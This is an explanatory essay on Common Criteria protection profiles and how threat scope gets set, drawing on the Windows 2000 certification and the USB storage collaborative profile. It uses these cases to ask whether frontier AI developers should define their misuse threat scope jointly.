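# Collaborative protection profiles and a shared threat scope for frontier AI

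## What a protection profile is

A protection profile is a document about a class of products, such as firewalls or smart cards. It lists the security threats every product in the class must counter, the conditions makers may assume, and the requirements that follow. Protection profiles belong to the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. Governments use the standard to choose equipment for sensitive networks, and companies use it to sell a product in many countries after a single evaluation. A collaborative protection profile is one that vendors, testing laboratories, certification bodies and governments write together.

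The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves which kinds of misuse their safety claims cover. It is an open question whether a jointly written list would work better, and the Common Criteria offers some thirty years of experience with this approach.

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates the standard to 1994, when the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged the separate American, Canadian and European criteria. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had joined the arrangement for recognising each other's certificates, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. The public list held 1,619 current products at the end of 2021, with 571 in the category for chips and smart cards. The participating governments publish their text as Common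 Criteria (2022), and ISO/IEC has since published a newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

### Who does what

An evaluation starts when the vendor, the company that makes the product, writes a security target (the document that fixes what the evaluation will cover). The vendor gives this to a testing laboratory, which is a private company, along with design papers and test results. The laboratory checks the evidence against the security target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In Australia, this body is part of the national cyber security centre. A country's system for licensing laboratories and issuing certificates is called its national scheme.

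The vendor also picks the laboratory. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, interviewed 18 people who work with the Common Criteria or the standard for aircraft software, and reviewed published criticism of both. One complaint was that vendors can choose a laboratory that charges less, takes less time or looks less closely. The certification body is only a partial check on this because, as an interviewee with an oversight role explained, overseers can't tell a sound argument from a faulty one when the design evidence is missing. Most vendors arrive with a finished product, sometimes with sales waiting on the certificate, so the laboratory has little influence on the design. Sun and colleagues cite an average cost of US$250,000 for the process and a usual duration of six months to a year.

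Buyers still have work to do after a product is certified. Under the Common Criteria, they should check that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their premises and staff meet the target's conditions, and that they install and run the product as its guidance prescribes. If any of these checks fails, they cannot rely on the certification.

### The thing evaluated and the two documents

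The target of evaluation is the software, firmware or hardware that the laboratory examines, usually with its manuals. It can be much smaller than the product sold. Examples in the Common Criteria include a smart card chip without its cryptographic processor, and the address-translation part of a firewall. An operating system can be configured in many ways, but the guidance for the evaluated version may permit only one. The standard forbids anyone to present the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. Catalogues of certified products still often give the full product's name, so a buyer has to read the security target to find out what the laboratory examined.

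The standard defines a protection profile as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of target. Its contents are nearly the same as those of a security target, which states the threats, assumptions and requirements against which the laboratory evaluates one particular product. The product's developer typically sponsors the security target. A protection profile's sponsor may be a community of users, a group of makers who want a minimum baseline, or a government that intends to buy only products that meet the profile. Ferreira and colleagues describe the profile for web browsers as having requirements for handling cookies securely, deleting browsing data and isolating the process that renders web pages.

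A vendor can write a security target without a protection profile and choose the threats itself, but if it claims conformance to a profile, the security target must address that profile's threats.

### From threats to tests

Both documents contain a security problem definition, which has three parts: threats, organisational security policies and assumptions.

A threat is a harmful action by an agent against something of value. The agent can be a hacker, a careless user or an accident, and a description of the threat can include the agent's skill, resources, opportunity and motive. One example in the Common Criteria is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment copying confidential files from a company network.

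The security target must state an objective that addresses each threat, and the vendor then translates that objective into functional requirements. With few exceptions, these come from a catalogue with fixed wording, so that evaluators know precisely what to check and readers can compare products. Suppose that someone might read confidential information on its way between A and B. The objective would be that the product keeps everything it sends between A and B confidential. The requirement could be an encrypted channel, with the vendor selecting a protocol such as TLS or IPsec. The laboratory can then capture the traffic and check whether it is readable.

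The standard requires this chain to be complete in both directions. Every threat needs at least one objective, and every objective for the product needs at least one requirement. In the other direction, every requirement must trace to an objective, and every objective to something in the security problem definition. These rules work well for catching a listed threat that has not been dealt with, but they cannot catch a threat that was left off the list. An omitted threat leads to no objective, requirement or test, and the tracing is still complete.

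The Common Criteria treats the security problem definition as "axiomatic" and puts the process of deriving it out of scope. A note adds that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of this definition, and that it is often worth spending significant resources on it. A laboratory cannot fail a product because this advice was not followed.

Organisational security policies, such as a government standard for passwords, are rules that apply whether or not anyone has an attacker in mind. Policies that the product has to enforce go through the same chain as threats and end in tests.

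An assumption is a condition that evaluators take as true of the product's surroundings, such as that the machine is in a locked room, its operators have been trained, or nobody connects it to an untrusted network. During the evaluation, assumptions "are not tested in any way". If the vendor assumes a locked room, for example, whoever owns the room is responsible for protecting the machine from intruders. If the evaluation covers the manual, the laboratory checks that the manual tells the buyer to restrict access, but it doesn't check anything else about intruders.

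A vendor may make assumptions about the product's surroundings but never about the product's own behaviour, and evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. A related rule bars misleading labels, so a vendor may not call a product a firewall if it is secure only when everyone who connects through it is benign. These rules exclude absurd assumptions, but they still allow a vendor to assume that the product sits in a locked room. The standard's own list of sample assumptions includes one that administrator consoles are in a restricted area.

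The developer can also narrow the scope after certification. When someone finds a new vulnerability in a product already in use, the developer can fix the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the vulnerability. Either change may invalidate the old result, and the product must be re-evaluated to keep its assurance. But if the developer rewrites the security target, the new certificate can be valid even though the product still has the vulnerability.

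### What an assurance level measures

Advertisements for certified products tend to feature the evaluation assurance level (EAL), a number from 1 to 7 that grades how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), names the levels from "functionally tested" at EAL1 to "formally verified design and tested" at EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product against a specification, reads the manuals and searches public sources for known weaknesses. It can do all of this without the vendor's help. From EAL4 up, the vendor must supply source code or hardware drawings. The laboratory's own search for vulnerabilities has five grades, rising from the first at EAL1 to the fifth at EAL6 and EAL7.

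The list of threats does not get longer as the assurance level rises. EAL1 does not require one, since the vendor may state only the functional requirements. For EAL2 through EAL7, the summary table in Part 5 lists the same single component for checking the security problem definition, so an evaluator at EAL7 applies the same criteria to the choice of threats as an evaluator at EAL2.

A high level is still useful information. It should match the attackers in the security target, and the Common Criteria gives as an example of inconsistency a document that names very capable attackers but provides for little or no vulnerability analysis. The level is therefore some indication of how hard the laboratory tested the product against the threats in the security target. Sun and colleagues warn that it "does not measure the security of the product", although if two security targets contain the same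 necessary security features, the higher level does indicate the more secure product. Two vendors who write their security targets separately have no particular reason to include the same features.

### Two routers

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, make the same kind of router for branch offices. No protection profile exists for these routers, so each company writes its own security target.

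Alder's customers manage their routers from headquarters, and Alder has put its effort into remote login. In its security target, Alder assumes that the router is in a locked room that only administrators can enter. Birch's router has a sturdy case and a well-protected console port (the socket where a technician plugs in a laptop), but its remote login page is old and weak. In its security target, Birch assumes that administrators work only at the router, connected by cable, and its guidance explains how to turn off remote administration.

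| Threat | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads traffic between branches | Laboratory tests it | Laboratory tests it |
| An attacker logs in as administrator over the network | Laboratory tests it | Assumption: no remote administration |
| An intruder opens the case or plugs into the console port | Assumption: locked room | Laboratory tests it |

Both routers pass at EAL4, so their entries in the catalogue look alike. An evaluator might have questioned Birch's assumption, because people manage many routers remotely, but the configuration exists and works.

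The buyer is a chain of pharmacies whose routers will sit under shop counters, within reach of customers, and whose four technicians work from one office. Alder's assumption is false in every shop, and Birch's would require a technician to drive to the shop for each change of settings. The buyer can compare the two products on encrypted traffic by reading both security targets, because both vendors drew on the same catalogue of requirements and both laboratories ran tests. For each of the other two threats, it has a test result for one product and only a stated assumption for the other. It cannot tell whether Alder's untested console port is unprotected. Re-evaluating Alder's router at EAL5 would not help, because the laboratory would examine the login and encryption more closely but still not test the port.

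A protection profile for branch routers could settle this. If it required the router itself to counter all three threats, Alder could not claim conformance while still assuming a locked room, because a conforming security target may not add an assumption that covers a threat the profile assigns to the product. The pharmacies could then compare the two routers threat by threat. But the profile could instead include the locked-room assumption, and both vendors would then skip the console port. The pharmacies could still compare the routers fairly, but their shops would be no safer.

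Whether it is reasonable to leave out a threat therefore depends on the reason. If nearly everyone who buys branch routers keeps them in locked rooms, the assumption is reasonable, since somebody else handles the threat. If Alder knows that its routers end up under counters and left the port out because a new case would cost too much, the omission is a convenient exclusion, meaning a threat left out because countering it is costly, not because it is unlikely or someone else's job. The assumption would be worded the same way in both cases, so a reader has to look outside the document to learn how the threats were chosen and who took part.

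### The same choice for AI misuse

Misuse of an AI model means that a person deliberately uses it to do harm, for instance to plan a chemical attack or break into a company's network. Misuse does not include accidents or harm that a model does without anyone directing it to.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models) states which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. The developer chooses which misuse threats the policy covers.

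A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The context plays much of the role that assumptions play in a security target, so a reader has to judge it along with the evidence.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps untrained people make a nerve agent, finds that it does not, and claims that the model is safe against chemical misuse. If the developer never considered a trained chemist, the claim has the same gap as Alder's certificate, however good the tests are, and more testing of novices will not close it. Should the developer that makes a misuse claim decide which threats it covers, or should developers, testers, governments and users decide together, in one public document that applies to them all?

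## Windows 2000 and products that set their own threat scope

On 29 October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, covering the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far. The effort had taken several years and millions of dollars. Richard Clarke, who chaired the US president's board on critical infrastructure, said such evaluations let buyers make informed decisions. The announcement did not name the protection profile the laboratory had used, which was written for organisations whose users mean no harm.

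### A profile for friendly users

The profile was the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. The NSA derived it from C2, a class of requirements in the Defense Department's 1985 security criteria. The overview describes the protection as appropriate for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The profile does not apply to systems that need protection against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers".

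The detailed assumptions match this. Authorised users cooperate, and administrators are competent and neither careless nor hostile (A.NO_EVIL_ADM). The machines are in buildings with controlled access. Every other system the product communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules, which excludes an ordinary Internet connection.

The NSA listed no threats. It derived all the objectives from three organisational security policies: only authorised users get in, they can access only the information they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. The standard allows this, but a buyer could not look up which attackers a conforming product would stop.

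Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) goes beyond the profile in places. It adds threats, policies and requirements, and brings encrypted files, the directory of user accounts and support for virtual private networks into the evaluation. It leaves out e-mail services, web-based applications, certificate authority services and firewall functions, which it classes as applications rather than parts of the operating system. The evaluated hardware was eight computer models from Compaq and Dell.

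The official account of the evaluation is *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the American national scheme that the NSA ran with the national standards institute. The report describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment", though users are trusted less than in the profile and may try to bypass the controls. As in the profile, one management is assumed to control the whole network, so an attacker on somebody else's network was out of scope.

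An appendix to the report describes two requirements of the profile that Windows 2000 did not strictly meet. For audit records, the profile requires both a filter that selects events before the system records them and a way to search the records afterwards, and Windows 2000 had only the search. The scheme decided that the profile's writers had meant either one, because the format for profiles could not express a choice. The other requirement was a test of the hardware that the software runs on. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that it did not apply because the evaluation already included the hardware, and the scheme agreed "after considerable discussion". Both decisions are defensible and the scheme published them, but they mean that the vendor had some influence over what the profile required, even though the NSA had written it.

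### Shapiro's criticism and the replies

Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the criticism that people in the field still linked to years later. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* circulated online in late 2002 and appeared in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in 2003. It paraphrased the profile's overview in plain English: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely.

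Shapiro mainly argued that an assurance level means nothing without the requirements behind it. A laboratory may confirm at EAL4 that a program always paints the screen red, but that is no use to someone who needs it black. The requirements for Windows 2000 were public, and Microsoft had spent millions to show that its product met them. Shapiro called them "an inadequate set of requirements" and thought them so weak that a more thorough evaluation had little point.

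In the essay, Shapiro also wrongly dismissed EAL4 as paperwork and claimed that evaluators at that level need not examine the software at all. Rick Smith, who had been through several evaluations, replied in RISKS Digest (2002), an online forum about the dangers of computers, that a vendor at EAL4 must show tests for each of its security requirements. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, quoted the evaluators' manual, under which evaluators also read a sample of the source code, and read more if they find something worrying.

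Neither Smith nor Jarvis defended the profile. Smith did not consider EAL4 an especially strong result, "particularly given the protection profile being used". Jarvis agreed that the requirements could not protect a system on the Internet, but asked who had ever claimed they could, given that they dated from 1985. Jarvis thought buyers should list the security functions they need and check the list against the security target, and did not blame the standard if they compared assurance levels instead.

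That is a fair defence of the standard, but Microsoft did little to encourage buyers to make such a check. Microsoft's *Overview*, a white paper for customers, introduces the profile as the replacement for C2 and omits the assumption about non-hostile users. The trade press was more careful. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) told administrators that the certificate showed Windows 2000 to be "securable", not secure, and that they would have to patch and configure it as the guidance required. Even this was optimistic for many offices. A company that e-mails its customers communicates with systems it does not manage, and no Windows setting can make the profile's assumption true for that company.

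### The same gap for every vendor

Peter Neumann, the moderator of RISKS Digest, added a note to Smith's letter. He thought the most fundamental problem was that the organisation seeking an evaluation sets the profile for it. That is a fair description of a security target, but this profile came from the NSA, and Microsoft only chose to use it.

Luman (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, observed that most commercial Unix vendors with an old C2 certificate were also getting EAL4 against this profile. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete then standardised for operating systems, and that Linux was no better in this respect, though harder to break into. Jarvis disputed that the profile was the most complete, because there was a stricter one with mandatory access rules, which users cannot relax for their own files. Jarvis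 and Shapiro agreed that Windows could not have met the stricter profile.

A buyer choosing between Windows 2000 and a commercial Unix was therefore better off than the pharmacies with their two routers, in that both vendors worked from one public list. But in The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft*, an unnamed security professional warned that Microsoft's additions to the profile could make it harder to compare products like for like. The larger problem was that the shared profile, like a router profile that assumes a locked room, excluded the threat that mattered most to many buyers. Neither certificate covered a determined attacker from outside.

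The NSA does not seem to have made this exclusion for its own convenience, since it had carried over requirements from 1985 and stated their limits openly. On the same mailing list, Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, disputed the profile's claim to suit a "moderate" level of risk. The word came from a time when computers were not routinely on the Internet, and Shapiro advised reading it as "low". The result was still convenient for vendors, who could go on certifying against assumptions that most of their customers no longer met. The profile lapsed on 9 December 2009, according to the sec-certs certificate database's entry *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

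### Products without a profile

Most certified products in the following decade did not conform to any profile. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, started from the 1,971 valid certificates on the official website and used a program to search their security targets for the standard's functional requirements. They could not process 95 of the security targets, which left 1,532 for certified products and 344 for products under maintenance, where evaluators look only at what has changed since the original certificate.

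They made six checks. Four were about whether buyers can compare products:

- whether profiles exist for each category of product
- whether products in the category conform to them
- whether similar products contain the same functional requirements
- whether products that claim the same profile do

The remaining two were whether vendors use the maintenance arrangement, and whether maintained products have publicly known vulnerabilities.

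Across product categories, an average of 14% of products conformed to at least one profile, but the rate varied widely (standard deviation of about 11 percentage points). Conformance was higher for hardware and firmware than for pure software. Few profiles were available in any category except chips and smart cards.

Kaluvuri and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. A profile usually comes from one group of customers, and a vendor that sells to everybody gains no advantage by conforming to it. Jarvis had offered another reason, that profiles need a lot of work from people independent of the vendors, and few such groups had done it. Kaluvuri and colleagues also cite a less charitable explanation from earlier critics, that vendors avoid profiles that would apply to them because they prefer to choose their own requirements. The 14% figure can't show which explanation is right, since the study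 does not report how many of the other products had a suitable profile available.

The researchers counted the functional requirements in 13 databases and 21 operating systems, all at EAL4 or slightly above. Products without a profile differed hugely. Those that claimed one still showed a "considerable difference", and the closest matches were mostly versions of the same product or products from one vendor. Later in the paper, the researchers describe the variation among profile-claiming products as "not so large". A profile probably narrowed the differences without removing them, as one would expect if other vendors added to their profiles as Microsoft had done. Some of the variation also reflects products that do different jobs, since the official category for operating systems included software for phones, an application server and several programs for running virtual machines.

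The study's biggest limitation on the question of threat scope is that it counts requirements, not threats. Two security targets with forty requirements each may cover different attackers, and a longer list may only mean that the product has more features. Kaluvuri and colleagues note that each product came with its own threats and assumptions, but they did not measure how much these differed. Their method would also have missed the problem with Windows 2000, which was in the assumptions. The data are old too, as the paper cites the certificate list as of 2012, the year the participating governments began the reform that led to collaborative profiles.

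The findings on maintenance are suggestive at best. Among databases at this level, 25% of the maintained products had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of the others. The researchers matched products to vulnerabilities by hand and do not claim that any of the vulnerabilities were in the configuration the laboratory evaluated.

### Listing the threats that remain

The Common Criteria recognition arrangement, under which governments recognise each other's certificates, has a rule about threats that an evaluation leaves out. An annex sets out what a certification body should put in its public report on a product, and section I.5.3, "Clarification of scope", calls for a list of threats that the evaluated functions do not counter. The section explains that some customers will otherwise assume that the product deals with these threats, but adds that listing all of them would be impractical.

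This rule already existed when Windows 2000 received its certificate. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's federal cyber security agency (BSI), the arrangement dated from May 2000 and a new one replaced it in September 2014. The new version kept the rule almost word for word. Yet the American report on Windows 2000 has headings for usage assumptions and environmental assumptions but none for clarification of scope. A careful reader could infer from the assumptions that the evaluation did not cover attacks from outside networks, but the report never lists them as a remaining threat.

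A proper list would have helped that reader, but it would have put little pressure on Microsoft. The certification body writes its report after the evaluation is over, and under the section on scope, a long list of remaining threats is not a reason to refuse the certificate. The vendor can therefore exclude a threat without penalty at that stage and save the expense of countering it. The list also depends on the judgement of whoever compiles it, so a threat that nobody considered will be missing from it too.

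In 2002, buyers who wanted to penalise the vendor by choosing another product would have found most of the commercial alternatives heading for certificates against the same profile. Some customers also needed a certified product. Jarvis describes an American policy of January 2000 that required a Common Criteria evaluation for products handling national security information. An agency under that policy could object to every exclusion and still have to buy one of the certified systems.

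The NSA had plainly disclosed the main exclusion in the profile's overview three years before the certificate. Shapiro's criticism depended on that passage, so publishing it did some good. But in December 2005, when Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 received their own EAL4 certificates, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) could still quote the same assumptions.

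## USB storage devices and the process for writing a collaborative profile

On 17 September 2012, the committee that manages the Common Criteria recognition arrangement met in Paris and agreed on a vision statement. The main aim was to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without making them much more expensive or slower to reach the market. For each class of product, a technical community of vendors, laboratories and governments would write a protection profile and testing instructions, so that different laboratories would reach comparable results at a reasonable cost. According to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*, a page that introduces the plan, the participating governments had until then mostly worked on the standard itself and on applying it consistently. Now they wanted profiles that several nations could use when buying equipment.

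The plan depended on many governments asking for the same profile, so that a vendor that conformed to it could sell to all of them. Vendors had little reason to conform to a profile that served one group of customers.

Some laboratories were unimpressed by the statement. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post from the testing company atsec, called it a list of "non-accomplishments". The post argued that the committee had failed to set a common and sufficiently high standard for evaluations, and that some nations no longer trusted each other's certificates at the levels they had once accepted. It also called for objective and repeatable evaluations, though its title suggests a worry that evaluators would just follow a script. These criticisms are about how laboratories test, and more consistent testing would not have closed the gap in the profile for Windows 2000.

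The governments tried out the new approach on encrypted USB storage devices. At least two of them already had their own profiles for these products. Germany had BSI's *Protection Profile for Portable Storage Media (PSMPP)* (2012), and Sweden had a profile for encrypted storage devices, of which sec-certs (2012) keeps a copy. Where no national rules existed, the Swedish profile directed vendors to use Sweden's list of approved cryptographic methods, and it recommended self-tests but did not require them. A vendor that wanted to sell the same device in both countries could therefore face two sets of requirements.

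### From request to publication

The USB group had to produce a profile and work out how later groups should produce theirs. Common Criteria's *International Technical Communities and Collaborative Protection Profiles* describes the general process as based on the USB prototype. The process remained a draft for years, and the governments released the official version only on 30 October 2023, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The table matches the USB profile's history to the steps in that later document.

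| Step | What it settles | USB storage devices |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The class of product | Encrypted USB storage |
| Decision on need | Whether the nations want a shared profile | Working group of 12 nations |
| Draft of the essential security requirements (ESR) | Uses, the attacker's access, exclusions | Version 2.0, 28 October 2013 |
| Public review of the ESR | Objections before detailed work begins | Eight nations' responses, October 2013 to August 2014 |
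| Formation and endorsement of the international technical community (iTC) | Members and rules for decisions | Terms of reference, 7 July 2014 |
| Drafting | Detailed threats, assumptions, requirements and tests | Version 0.6 of the security problem definition, 29 August 2014 |
| Public review of the profile | Objections to the full text | From 30 July 2015, and again until 21 December 2018 |
| Publication | The final text | Final version 13 December 2019, on the portal 10 November 2020 |
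| Maintenance | Corrections and new threats | No project manager in May 2021 |

Governments have the most control at the start. They decide whether a profile is worth having, and their management committee endorses the iTC. In the USB case, their working group also wrote the ESR, the plain-language document that sets the use cases, threats and exclusions. Vendors cannot bypass them by forming their own group. Under the *Technical Community Policy Guidance* (2024) of the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), where the participating nations handle technical matters, an ordinary technical community must become an iTC through the 2023 procedure before it can write a collaborative profile.

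Once the iTC exists, its members take over. Common Criteria says an iTC should include at least developers, government experts who know the threats, and evaluators. It asks developers to send engineers, and warns that marketing staff may help at the first meeting but cannot do the work that follows. Private buyers, such as a pharmacy chain, are not on this list. They could comment during a public review, but would otherwise have to rely on governments wanting the same things.

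The process document requires at least two vendors. It also requires the iTC to follow six principles that a World Trade Organization committee set out in 2000 for bodies that write international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Members decide by consensus or by vote.

The two-vendor rule prevents a single company from writing a profile around its own product. It is less effective against a weakness the whole industry shares. If Alder and Birch both made routers with a poor console port, both would gain if the profile assumed that routers are kept in a locked room, so requiring two vendors would not help. Openness helps more, since it lets in a rival with a better port or a laboratory that knows how easily the port can be attacked. The government experts can also object,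 but they could lose if the iTC settles the dispute by vote.

The development board does not hear appeals about the threats, because the international technical community (iTC) owns the content of the profile. The board approves only the supporting documents, which tell laboratories how to test. Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Device* (2018), a draft of the supporting document for USB devices, describes its purpose as defining what an evaluator does to check each functional requirement. The board checks whether these instructions comply with the standard and its general evaluation method.

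Even this power has weakened. According to an early version of Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, laboratories in 2015 could use a supporting document while the board was still reviewing it. If the board found faults, the iTC had a reasonable time to correct them, and evaluators used the general method instead for the faulty parts. Under a later version of the same page, the first national scheme to use a document reviews it. If that scheme reports no problem, the document counts as approved for everybody, though the board also orders checks of selected documents twice a year.

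### How the ESR excludes a threat

A threat scope first becomes public in the ESR. The ESR must state what access the attacker has, such as whether the attacker holds the device or can only reach it over a network. It may also name threats that the profile will not cover. The process document gives the example of a device that an attacker compromises and then returns to its user.

Good encryption makes the files on a stolen USB stick unreadable, but it doesn't protect them if the thief tampers with the stick and returns it. The thief could open the stick, change its electronics to record the passphrase, and put it back on the owner's desk. After the owner typed in the passphrase, the thief could steal the stick again and read the files. To prevent this, a vendor would need hardware that resists tampering or at least shows signs of it, which costs more than encryption alone.

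A vendor that writes its own security target can make the same exclusion, but outsiders usually learn of it only when the certificate is published. An exclusion in the ESR is public before the iTC has written any requirements, so anyone who needs protection against returned devices can object while it is still easy to change.

The iTC still has to turn the ESR into a security problem definition, with detailed threats and assumptions, and then into requirements. In doing so, its members choose how skilled an attacker to assume, which properties of the data to protect, and which requirements to make optional. Any of these choices can narrow the scope further, and the USB profile has examples of all three.

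### What the USB profile covers

USB iTC's *Collaborative Protection Profile for USB Portable Storage Devices* covers devices that carry sensitive data between two computers or store it for a long time. It does not apply to phones, cameras or media players. All encryption must take place on the device, so a vendor cannot leave it to a driver on the computer.

A conforming device generates a random key and encrypts the user's files with it. It derives a second key from the user's passphrase and uses that to encrypt the first key, sometimes through intermediate keys. The device stores neither the passphrase nor an unencrypted key that could open the files. Someone who removes the memory chip and reads it therefore gets only encrypted data, and must find the passphrase or break the encryption to read the files.

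The profile lists five threats:

- An attacker reads the user's files, through the normal connection or by opening the device.
- An attacker changes the system data, such as the device's firmware or the software it supplies to a computer.
- An attacker obtains a key, or works it out because the device generated it with too little randomness.
- An attacker guesses the passphrase by trying one after another.
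- An attacker installs an unauthorised update, or puts back an old version with a known weakness.

For each threat, the profile lists the requirements that counter it and includes a paragraph explaining how they do so. For instance, the device must counter guessing by deleting the key to the files after a set number of consecutive failures, which makes the files permanently unreadable. It must also test its encryption and firmware at startup, which Sweden had only recommended.

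Some exclusions come from four assumptions, which cover the user's training, lost devices, the computer and the connection to it. Others follow from the definition of an attacker, the list of things worth protecting and the choice of optional requirements.

| What happens | How the profile treats it |
|---|---|
| A finder plugs in the device, or opens it and reads the chip | A threat, which mandatory requirements counter |
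| A finder tries thousands of passphrases | A threat, which mandatory requirements counter |
| A finder alters the device and returns it | Assumption: the user discards a device that may have been altered |
| Malware on the owner's computer copies the files | Assumption: the computer is free of such malware |
| A colleague who has a valid passphrase copies the files | Outside the definition of an attacker |
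| Someone wipes or damages the files | Outside the listed threats, since user data needs only confidentiality |
| Someone reinstalls old firmware with a known weakness | A threat, but specific protection is optional |
| Someone breaks the encryption itself | Outside the stated scope |

A buyer who read only the assumptions would learn of just two of these six gaps. The gap about damaged files is easy to overlook. The profile protects system data against modification but user data only against disclosure, so none of the five threats covers an attacker who wants to destroy the files. The rule about wrong guesses makes destroying them easier, because anyone who holds the device can enter wrong passphrases until it deletes the key. That trade-off makes sense for someone who carries copies of secret files, but less sense for someone whose only copy is on the device, and long-term storage is one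 of the two intended uses.

Under the profile, a device that accepts firmware updates must verify them, for example by checking a digital signature. But an old update from the vendor also has a valid signature. The profile's description of the threat includes installing old firmware, but vendors may leave out the requirement that would block this attack. A buyer therefore cannot assume that every conforming product blocks every attack in the list of threats.

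The profile also requires devices to resist only attackers with "basic attack potential", the lowest grade that evaluators assign based on an attacker's combined expertise, time, knowledge and equipment. The assurance requirements are close to those of EAL1, with more specific tests in the supporting document.

### The returned device

The USB profile includes the process document's example as an assumption, A.LOST_DEVICE. An owner who has lost the device or left it unattended, and suspects that an attacker has tampered with it, is to throw it away.

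The profile assumes that owners will discard a stick if they suspect tampering. This is reasonable for a stick that disappears for a week and comes back in the post, because the owner knows that something has happened and a new stick is cheap. The assumption is harder to defend for a stick left on a hotel desk for an hour, because a careful attacker will try to leave no sign of tampering. The start-up tests might reveal altered firmware, but the profile doesn't require a tamper-evident seal or case. Owners who followed the rule strictly would discard the stick every time they left it unattended, and few people will do that.

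The exclusion saves vendors money, so it may have been made for their convenience. But the governments that prepared the work were also prospective customers, and the owner can easily deal with the clearest cases. The exclusion looks reasonable for lost devices but too generous for unattended ones.

The rule of exact conformance limits a vendor that wants to do better than the profile. Its security target must contain every mandatory requirement of the profile, may add the profile's optional ones, and may contain no others. The rule makes products easier to compare by preventing additions like Microsoft's for Windows 2000, but it also means that a vendor with a tamper-evident case cannot have the case tested as part of the same evaluation. To get credit for the case, the vendor would have to persuade the iTC to add a suitable requirement to the profile, and competitors could then claim it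 too.

### Position statements and endorsement statements

Governments cannot dictate a profile's content, but they can decide whether to buy products that conform to it. Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Device Position Statements* describes the two kinds of document in which governments make their intentions public.

A position statement is a free-form, non-binding comment on a profile or one of its drafts. An endorsement statement is a formal commitment, made after publication, in which a nation explains how it will use the profile. For example, the nation might make conformance mandatory, preferred or recommended in government purchasing, or put conforming products on an approved list. Vendors can use these statements to estimate whether writing a profile will be worth the work.

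The Australian statement shows how a government can use the ESR as leverage. In its *Position Statement* (2014), the Australasian Certification Authority agreed that such devices were needed and that the ESR described their security functions appropriately. It said it would recommend endorsing the finished profile for government purchasing if the profile met the intent of the ESR, but it reserved the right to change its position at any stage. An iTC that dropped part of the ESR would therefore have risked losing a government customer.

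Position statements also let dissenters publish their objections. Suppose a foreign ministry's staff often leave their sticks in hotel rooms, and the iTC refuses to cover returned devices. The ministry's government can publish a statement that the profile does not meet this need. Other buyers with the same problem can then find it, and vendors learn that somebody might pay for a solution. This improves on the list of remaining threats in a certification report because the people who want the threat covered write the objection themselves, and they can do so before any product is certified. But the iTC does not have to change the profile in response, and a conforming product can still pass.

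### What became of the profile

Interest was considerable at first. The 12 nations in the working group were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Devices*. Eight published position statements, and those from Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Turkey are still listed as to be announced.

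The profile acknowledges representatives of industry, government agencies and testing laboratories but names none of them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the profile itself which companies took part, or whether makers of cheap USB sticks outnumbered makers of tamper-resistant ones.

The threats do not seem to have caused the long delay. The iTC had a security problem definition by August 2014 and a full draft for public review in July 2015. It issued five more drafts by January 2016, the last in response to comments from Japan. The next version took eight months, the one after that two years, and the final version another 14 months. The revision history lists no change to the threats, though several entries record only that the iTC had dealt with comments. Cryptography comes up repeatedly, especially the requirements for random numbers.

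Some of this work applied to all collaborative profiles. The government working group had proposed four documents on how to specify and test cryptography in them, so that each community would not have to invent its own approach. The USB community then had to keep its profile current with the work of the board's cryptography group. When the draft went out for review in late 2018, its supporting document still lacked complete instructions for testing random number generation.

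Other communities published the first four collaborative profiles on 27 February 2015, five months before the USB draft reached public review. One was for network devices, one for firewalls and two for drive encryption, and Common Criteria lists an endorsement statement for each. The drive encryption profiles overlap with the USB one. According to Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption*, they are meant to protect data on a lost device and can cover external media with a USB connection. A maker of encrypted USB drives could therefore have another profile to choose from.

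Germany also continued to set its own requirements. BSI's *Secure Mobile Data Storage Device* (2019) describes a national profile for portable storage that holds information at the lowest German level of classification. This version is dated 30 August 2019, less than four months before the iTC finished the shared profile. Germany had shown early interest in the USB work, publishing a position statement on it in 2014, but did not rely on the shared profile alone.

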